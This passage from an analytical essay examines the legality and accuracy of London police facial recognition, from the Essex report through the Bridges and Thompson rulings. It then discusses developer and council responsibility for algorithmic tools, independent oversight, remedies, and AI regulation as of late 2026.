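The eight correct matches were 19% of the 42 alerts and 36% of the 22 completed checks. The 19% measures the software's alerts before any officer had judged them. It is a minimum, because some of the four people who disappeared may have been on the watchlist. If all four were, and officers rejected only wrong matches, the software was right 12 times out of 42, or 29%. The 36% measures the software and the officers together. It matters most to a person the police have just stopped, because they had the wrong person in nearly two out of three completed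 checks.

The officers did improve the result. If all 16 matches they rejected were wrong, the software made 30 known mistakes and the officers caught 16 of them. The other 14 led to an identity check of the wrong person. These numbers are small enough that chance could have changed them a lot. A standard 95% confidence interval for the share of checks that found the right person, eight out of 22, runs from about 20% to 57%.

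Dividing the mistakes by the number of faces scanned makes the system look far better than dividing them by the number of alerts. Suppose the cameras scanned 30,000 people, of whom ten were on the watchlist. The software finds eight of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others, which makes about 30 false alerts. Its error rate per face is about 0.1%, yet only eight of its 38 alerts, or 21%, are correct. Both figures are accurate. The error rate per face is low because almost nobody in the crowd is on the watchlist, and it measures how likely a passer-by is to be wrongly flagged. An officer deciding whether to believe an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are correct.

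Fussey and Murray sent the Met a draft so that it could correct factual errors. The force reviewed it but chose not to use its right of reply. The Met moved from trials to full operational use in January 2020.

### Why the trials might have been unlawful

Fussey and Murray concluded that it was "highly possible" a court would hold the trials unlawful, for reasons involving two parts of the three-part test.

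The first was the legal basis. No law explicitly authorised the police to use live facial recognition. The Met's documents listed the common law and five statutes, but four of the statutes covered only public access to information or how the police may use the technology. That left the common law and the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, which at most implied a power to use it. The Met had also published no clear guidance online, so Londoners could hardly foresee when the police would scan them or whom the police were looking for.

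The watchlists made this worse. The main criterion was that a person was "wanted", which could mean by a court or merely by the police for questioning. Other criteria covered people who were at risk or vulnerable. Officers had to assemble each entry by hand from several databases, and some of the information was out of date. The system flagged some people for a serious offence that the courts had already dealt with, and officers then arrested them for a lesser one that would probably not have put them on the list. Such arrests weaken a force's case for the cameras if it justifies them by pointing to serious crime.

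The other problem was necessity. Although the Met had written several impact and risk assessments, Fussey and Murray saw no document that clearly explained why the deployments were necessary. The force had not effectively considered alternatives, and its watchlist criteria did not make clear how serious an offence had to be. Under Murray's later procedure, the Met would have failed the comparison of alternatives and given poor answers on need and circumstances of use.

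The Met also had alternatives for the trial itself. Testers in Berlin put volunteers on the watchlist, and American testers measured the technology's performance without police stopping anyone. Fussey and Murray could not tell whether the Met had considered either method. Most of the effort in London went into technical performance, and the researchers found no clear plan for measuring whether the cameras helped officers catch people. If the trials had measured that, the Met could have made a good argument that it needed a live operation.

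Mixing research with policing also made consent hard to obtain. People may refuse to take part in a study, but a police officer may be suspicious of someone who refuses by avoiding the cameras. In the control room, decisions about matches were inconsistent, and Fussey and Murray found a presumption to intervene, meaning that officers leaned towards stopping a person whom the software had flagged. McGregor and colleagues feared this kind of deference to an algorithm.

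These findings concern only the trials. Fussey and Murray expressly drew no conclusion about whether the police may ever lawfully use live facial recognition. Their phrase "highly possible" was a prediction about what a court would decide.

### The Bridges ruling

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal decided a similar case from Wales, in which Ed Bridges had challenged South Wales Police over its use of the technology. The court ruled that the force had breached the right to privacy because its rules were not clear enough to count as law. One watchlist category covered "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone, and no document contained criteria for choosing locations. In a later High Court judgment, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, Holgate and Farbey (2026) call these two defects the "who question" and the "where question".

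The Court of Appeal also held that the Welsh force had broken the law by not properly assessing the risks to people's rights in its data protection impact assessment, and by not doing enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

The ruling supports much of the Essex criticism of vague watchlists and missing guidance. The judges worked from the Welsh force's own documents, so the ruling isn't evidence that the Essex report influenced them. They also didn't require a statute that names the technology, since clear published policies could be enough. Fussey and Murray's emphasis on explicit authorisation might have suggested a stricter requirement.

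The Court of Appeal's ruling went against the Essex view on necessity. Holgate and Farbey recount that the court rejected Bridges's argument that the deployments were disproportionate. It considered the effect on a passer-by whom the police neither sought nor stopped to be negligible. It also held that proportionality was a matter of judgment, "not multiplication", so the number of people affected did not give this small effect more weight.

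That reasoning makes sense if the only harm is a brief scan followed by deletion. It is less convincing if the harm is that people change where they go or which protests they join, because that depends on how many cameras there are. Murray notes that a short deployment in one place affects rights differently from a permanent citywide system. The Court of Appeal was assessing the effect on people the software does not flag, so its assessment leaves open how much weight a mistaken stop deserves.

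### Shaun Thompson's case

Police stopped Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works with young people affected by violence, in this way near London Bridge station in February 2024. The Met's software had matched him with his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers doubted the match but questioned him, and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. According to *Facial recognition fight*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, the stop lasted more than 20 minutes, although Thompson produced several identity documents.

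Thompson and the group's director, Silkie Carlo, went to court in May 2024. The Met paid Thompson a settlement and, in September 2024, replaced its policy. The new policy addresses many of the questions in Murray's procedure. Police may use the cameras only in crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect major events and critical infrastructure, or where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person is likely to be present. The policy specifies who may go on each watchlist, and a senior officer must decide that each deployment is proportionate. The Met must immediately delete the biometric data of unmatched people.

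Thompson and Carlo argued that the policy still left officers too much discretion. The High Court disagreed on 21 April 2026. According to its *Press Summary* (2026), the judges found that the policy's limits together prevented officers from acting on a whim. They took the policy's phrase "operational experience" to mean the force's accumulated evidence, not one officer's hunch.

The hotspot rule is nevertheless broad. An area about 300 to 500 metres across qualifies if its crime rate, or the speed at which crime there is rising, is in the top quarter for the local command unit. If officers applied the rule to every such area, between a quarter and half would qualify, even in a command unit with little crime. The relevant offences for a hotspot watchlist can include theft and damage to property as well as terrorism and kidnap.

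But a broad power can still be clear, and the claimants challenged only the policy's clarity. Breadth matters more to whether the cameras are necessary and proportionate, which Thompson and Carlo chose not to argue. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, also stresses how much the narrow challenge left unanswered. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether the Met's scanning of shoppers to find suspected thieves is worth the intrusion. When the judgment came out, Big Brother Watch said that Thompson was seeking to appeal.

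### The position in December 2026

Police in London now use facial recognition on a much larger scale than in the trials. According to Big Brother Watch, 4.2 million faces were scanned in 2025. In a six-month pilot that ended in March 2026, the Met mounted cameras on lampposts and other street fixtures in Croydon, in south London. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and that police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people. The force planned to install similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. In October, *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), in the newsletter Crow's Nest, cited local press reports that Oxford Street would have permanent cameras from December.

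In November, the Met began a trial in which 100 officers carry handheld facial recognition devices, a move that Big Brother Watch (2026) reported and criticised. Scanning one person's face to identify them resembles the check at Murray's passport desk. Handheld scans may therefore be easier to justify as a continuation of existing practice than cameras that scan everyone, provided officers have a lawful reason to check that person.

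The 2019 error rates should not be used to judge today's systems, because the software and the rules have changed. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced that independent testers had examined the algorithm in government-funded camera vans, but it gave no error rates. It also cited the Met's figures for Croydon, where crime fell by 10.5% from the previous year. Without a comparison with similar areas that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of that fall the cameras caused. The number of arrests is better evidence of usefulness, but applying Murray's fourth step also requires knowing how many of the 173 people officers could have found by ordinary means.

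Parliament has still not passed a law specifically on police facial recognition. On 4 November 2026 the government said it would introduce one, with a statutory code of practice, compulsory independent testing for bias, and a new watchdog. The Home Office acknowledged that the existing rules form a "patchwork". The need for clearer law was one of the main points in the Essex report seven years earlier, though the government credits a public consultation for its plan to legislate.

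Under the proposal, police use of facial recognition must be proportionate and "intelligence led", and officers may use it only when they believe that wanted people "could be present" in an area. Read literally, that is a weak limit, because wanted people could be present in almost any busy part of London. The Met's own policy is stricter for deployments based on specific intelligence and requires that the person is likely to be there.

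William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he asked what the measures of necessity and proportionality would be, and which rules would go into the law itself and which into the code. He also expects facial recognition to spread into existing camera networks, body-worn video and drones, which would bring it much closer to Murray's example of a step-change. When he wrote on 17 November, the government had not yet put its Police Reform Bill before Parliament. Eight days later, the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) announced that MPs would examine whether new police technologies, including live facial recognition, deliver the benefits the police expect.

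## Dividing responsibility, overseeing use and providing remedies

An impact assessment protects people only if someone has to act on it, and public bodies often buy their algorithms from outside suppliers. McGregor and colleagues mention a tool that London councils and private suppliers were reportedly using in 2018 to score children's risk of neglect or abuse from several agencies' records. If such a score is wrong, the family needs to know whether the supplier or the council is responsible.

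### The developer and the council

The Essex framework gives each organisation duties over what it controls. Suppose a company sells a neglect-scoring tool to a council. The company has to look for ways the tool could harm people's rights and guard against them. Because it is selling the tool, it also has to think about what buyers will do with it. McGregor and colleagues suggest that it may need to specify:

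- the circumstances in which it means buyers to use the tool, such as choosing which families to offer help;
- how many records the tool needs, and of what quality;
- how accurate the results are.

The council must then carry out its own impact assessment, because the company can't know how good the council's records are or what its social workers will do when a child scores highly. Families who depend on public housing and benefits appear in more official records than families who pay for help privately, so the council has to check whether the tool treats signs of poverty as signs of neglect. If the company won't release enough information for this assessment, the council shouldn't buy the tool.

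Suppose the specification is defective. The company says that housing and benefits records are enough, but it tested the tool only when school attendance records were included too. The council follows the instructions, and social workers investigate dozens of families for no good reason. Under the Essex rule, the company, not the council, is responsible.

The result changes if the council bought the tool to offer families help and later uses it to decide which children to take into care. The council should have done a new assessment, so it is responsible for the harm. The company avoids responsibility only if it met its own duties, which included considering later uses. It would struggle to show this if it knew its customers were using the tool for care decisions and said nothing.

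The rule for defective specifications can't be right as far as the family is concerned. The council is part of the state, and its investigation interferes with family life whoever wrote the software. In *Costello-Roberts v United Kingdom* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state does not escape responsibility by delegating its obligations to private bodies. If the council could blame the company, the family could claim only against the company, which IHRL doesn't bind. The rule makes more sense for deciding who pays in the end. The council would compensate the family, then recover the money from the company under their contract. McGregor and colleagues leave room for this reading, since they say in a footnote that their division is illustrative and that responsibility depends on the case.

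The Essex proposal doesn't discuss what happens if the company and the council both comply and harm still follows. If the council takes a child from its parents without adequate reasons, the state has violated their right to family life, however carefully everyone prepared. But a failure to protect a child is a violation only if the council didn't take reasonable steps given what it knew or should have known. In *Z and Others v United Kingdom* (2001), the European Court found a violation where a council had left four children in severe neglect for more than four years despite repeated reports. A low score would not excuse a council that failed to act on reports like those. If the low score was all the council had, and it had good grounds to trust the tool, there may be no violation and the child may have no right to a remedy under IHRL. The council would still have to reconsider the tool,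 since it would now know about the failure.

Some organisations help develop the tools they use, which blurs the line between developer and buyer. Durham Constabulary, an English police force, worked with statisticians at the University of Cambridge to build HART, which helps decide which suspects can avoid prosecution by joining a rehabilitation programme. A force that helps design its own tool can't claim that it only followed the developer's instructions.

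### Models sold without a fixed use

The division of responsibility depends on the developer knowing what the tool is for, but developers sell general-purpose language models for almost any use. A social worker can paste a case file into a chatbot and ask how worried to be about a child. The developer can't state how accurate the answer will be, because it never designed or tested the model for that job.

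The Essex rule works badly here if applied literally. If the maker specifies no intended use, it is hard to call any use a misuse. If the maker's terms forbid using the model for decisions about children, most of the responsibility passes to a council that knows far less about the model than the maker.

A better version would treat whoever decides what a language model is used for as the developer for that use. A software firm that builds a neglect-scoring product on the model would have to specify and test the product. If the council's own staff built it, the council would have these duties as well as its duties as the user. The model's maker would still have to tell the firm or council about the model's limits and known failures. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. An organisation that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on a provider's duties, and model makers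 must give information to the developers who build on their models. This goes beyond the Essex proposal but keeps its principle that duties should fall on whoever has control.

### Independent oversight

A council that assesses its own purchase of an algorithm has an interest in approving it, so McGregor and colleagues want independent oversight as well as internal checks. For algorithms used in public decisions, they suggest a body with a basis in legislation and enough resources, including technical expertise. A statute can protect the body from ministers who dislike its findings and give it the power to demand documents, but it would need money and engineers to make much use of those documents.

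The model comes from state surveillance, where the European Court treats oversight as a core requirement. The 2018 report by McGregor and colleagues adds that an overseer should investigate and continuously monitor how organisations use AI, and that parliamentary committees, judicial bodies and specialised courts could share the work. The 2019 article goes further and has the overseer help decide whether an organisation may use an algorithm at all. For the neglect tool, the council would involve the overseer before signing a contract.

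The UK had just set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation when the article appeared. McGregor and colleagues found it interesting but concluded that it could not be an effective oversight body because it could only give advice. The government described the centre as partly an interim measure to test its functions before creating an advisory body established by law. Even if that body had been created, it would not necessarily have had the power to stop anything.

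Parliament had passed no such statute by February 2024, when the government renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government had closed the centre's outside advisory board in 2023. As a government unit meant to help organisations adopt AI, it is further from the Essex model than the original centre was. The UK's data protection regulator is closer to the model because it is established by statute and can order an organisation to stop processing data, but its remit is limited to personal data and doesn't cover the full range of rights.

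### Remedies for people as well as software

Suppose an audit finds that the tool gave inflated scores to families who had moved house often, and the company corrects the error within a week. This helps families assessed later, but not the families whom social workers have already investigated, or a child whom they placed in care.

According to the 2018 report, as soon as an assessment revealed the problem, the council would have to end the harm by having the tool redesigned or taking automation out of the decision. It would also have to notify the people affected so that they could seek redress, because a family may not know that software played a part in the social worker's visit.

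Notice of this kind depends on the council finding the problem and admitting it. Outsiders may not even be able to tell which public bodies use algorithms. The report describes how the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University had to send freedom of information requests to find out, and how a UN expert struggled to map the automation in Universal Credit, Britain's main welfare benefit.

That is why the 2019 article says that broad standing may be necessary. Standing is the right to bring a case, which courts usually reserve for people who can show that the conduct affected them. McGregor and colleagues would also let people sue if they suspect that an algorithm harmed them but can't prove it. *Zakharov v Russia* (2015), which they cite on a different point, is a good precedent for this. The European Court let a man challenge secret phone surveillance without proof that anyone had listened to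 his calls, because the law exposed every phone user to it and Russian courts offered no effective remedy. On the same reasoning, any family whose records the council fed into the tool should be able to sue. Some would turn out to have suffered no harm, but a judge could dismiss the weakest cases early because each family would need an "arguable claim".

The council may also run its own complaints procedure. Lawyers disagree about whether people should have to use one that isn't independent of the organisation they are complaining about. Either way, McGregor and colleagues consider it critical that the state provides independent complaint bodies, such as an ombuds office, and effective remedies in court.

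A family that wins is entitled to reparation. Compensation is the familiar form, but the family may care more about getting the child back, or about having the council correct its file and tell the school and the police that the score was wrong. The state also has to hold those responsible to account and prevent a repetition. Preventing a repetition includes repairing the software, but that may not be enough. If social workers had stopped questioning high scores, the council would also have to change how they work. McGregor and colleagues also raise the possibility of remedies driven by algorithms. For instance, software could search old cases for other families affected by the same error.

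### Companies beyond the reach of international law

The framework's main weakness, which the Essex lawyers concede, is that IHRL places no direct obligations on companies, and a global company works in many countries whose rules and enforcement differ. Su expects companies to favour profits over rights when the two conflict, and sees little that international bodies can do beyond stigmatising them. If someone proved that a surveillance company such as China's SenseNets was systematically violating the rights of Uighurs in Xinjiang, there would be no clear legal remedy.

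The best reply is that international law was always meant to work mainly through national courts. Su describes a case in Arkansas, where the state used an algorithm to cut disabled people's home care. Some severely disabled people went for hours without food, medicine or access to a toilet until a court stopped the state from using the algorithm. But the lawyers won under ordinary state law, by arguing that Arkansas had not given the public proper notice of the change. The case shows that courts can provide the remedies the Essex lawyers want, but not that IHRL leads them to do so. Su also says that people in countries without robust courts can't get remedies this way.

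A company's home country can sometimes fill the gap. In *Nevsun Resources Ltd v Araya* (2020), Eritrean workers sued a Canadian mining company over alleged forced labour and torture at a mine in Eritrea. The Supreme Court of Canada refused to dismiss the case. The majority also thought that some rules of customary international law, which binds states without a treaty, might apply directly to companies. The claim that companies have no direct duties is therefore less secure than it was in 2019. Still, the court left the question for a trial, and the rules at issue prohibited the gravest abuses, such as slavery, which are far more serious than a biased credit score.

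Su's second objection is that human rights cases focus on individuals and leave the causes of their problems in place. A family might win its case against the council without reversing the budget cuts that made a cheap scoring tool attractive. Su cites research finding that court cases over social rights in the Global South have tended to benefit the middle and upper classes more than the poor.

Su also partly answers the objection by pointing out that rights can require states to change institutions. The European Court has required such changes in some cases about the right to life and the ban on torture. The Essex framework also allows for them, since non-repetition can mean changing how a whole service works. But much of the objection stands, because a court can order a council to check its scores much more easily than it can order a government to hire social workers.

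Su's most damaging objection is that companies may treat compliance as a checklist, so that impact assessments, the framework's main tool, work against its aims. Facebook commissioned an assessment of its business in Myanmar after UN investigators said it had played a "determining role" in stirring up hatred of the Rohingya minority. According to Su, the assessment cleared the company of causing or contributing to harm, and two outside researchers later found that it had not adequately examined the most important effects. A company can also use the records of its assessment to defend itself against the people it harmed.

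This is a strong argument against assessments that nobody checks. When a court checks them, they may fail to protect the organisation that relies on them, and can even count against it. Nevsun had a human rights policy and an outside assessment that called the risk of child labour at the mine "remote", but neither kept it out of court. In the *Bridges* case on facial recognition, the Welsh police force lost partly because its data protection assessment was inadequate. The Essex proposal therefore depends heavily on its overseers and courts, and a government that adopted only the impact assessments would get roughly what Su fears.

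### What binds in late 2026

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is the closest match to the Essex proposal. Wahl describes it in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* as the first legally binding international instrument on the subject. It covers the whole life cycle of AI systems and requires states to provide remedies, manage risks to rights and set up independent oversight with the necessary powers, expertise and resources.

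But the convention isn't in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the UK and the United States. Only the European Union had ratified it, and the EU isn't a member of the Council of Europe.

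Even in force, the convention would leave companies with different duties in different places, because each state can choose how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". The Council of Europe has also published HUDERIA, a method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its users analyse the context, consult the people affected, assess the risks and plan how to reduce them, then repeat the process as the system changes. HUDERIA resembles the impact assessment the Essex lawyers wanted, but no state has to follow it.

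The likeness between the Essex article and the convention's provisions on oversight and the life cycle may come from shared sources. McGregor and colleagues took their criteria for an oversight body partly from a 2015 Council of Europe paper on security services, and they cite the organisation's 2018 study of algorithms and human rights. The UN Secretary-General's 2020 citation shows that people at the UN used the article, but not that the UN adopted the article's views on developers, oversight or standing.

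In the EU, Article 27 of the AI Act makes part of the proposal a legal duty. Public bodies and private providers of public services must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they deploy most high-risk systems, as Future of Life Institute's *Article 27* sets out. Some lenders and insurers must do the same. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who qualifies for public benefits and services but doesn't name child protection, so even a council in France might dispute that the Act covers its child neglect tool.

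An amending regulation has also postponed that duty for high-risk systems of this kind from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Suppliers may keep selling a model that was lawfully on the market before the new date, with no added obligations, as long as its design stays the same. The delay also weakens the convention, because the EU has declared that it will apply the convention to companies through the AI Act. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May, eight days after the EU's legislators reached a political agreement on the amendments (Fazlioglu, *Rewriting the rules of AI*).

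The assessment itself may become less demanding. *Article 27 fundamental rights impact assessment for high risk AI systems* lets an organisation reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment, and requires the EU's AI Office to produce a template questionnaire, including an automated tool. Reuse avoids duplication, but a form that software helps to fill in is close to the checklist that Su warned about. Organisations generally have to send the results to a regulator, but they don't need its approval before they start using the system.

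Oversight has grown stronger in one area, systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Cuatrecasas explains that the AI Office now has sole authority over most of these systems and can inspect premises and impose fines. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had no comparable powers. But the AI Office is part of the European Commission, so it isn't independent in the way the Essex lawyers wanted.

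Governments were still negotiating the UN treaty on business and human rights in October 2025, seven years after its first draft. Recent versions would mostly require states to make companies liable under national law, so even a finished treaty would depend on states to ratify it and enforce those laws.

For now, a family in England would have to challenge the neglect tool under the Human Rights Act 1998 and the country's data protection and equality laws, as Ed Bridges did with facial recognition. Those laws bind the council, but the Human Rights Act doesn't normally bind the company that sold the tool to the council.
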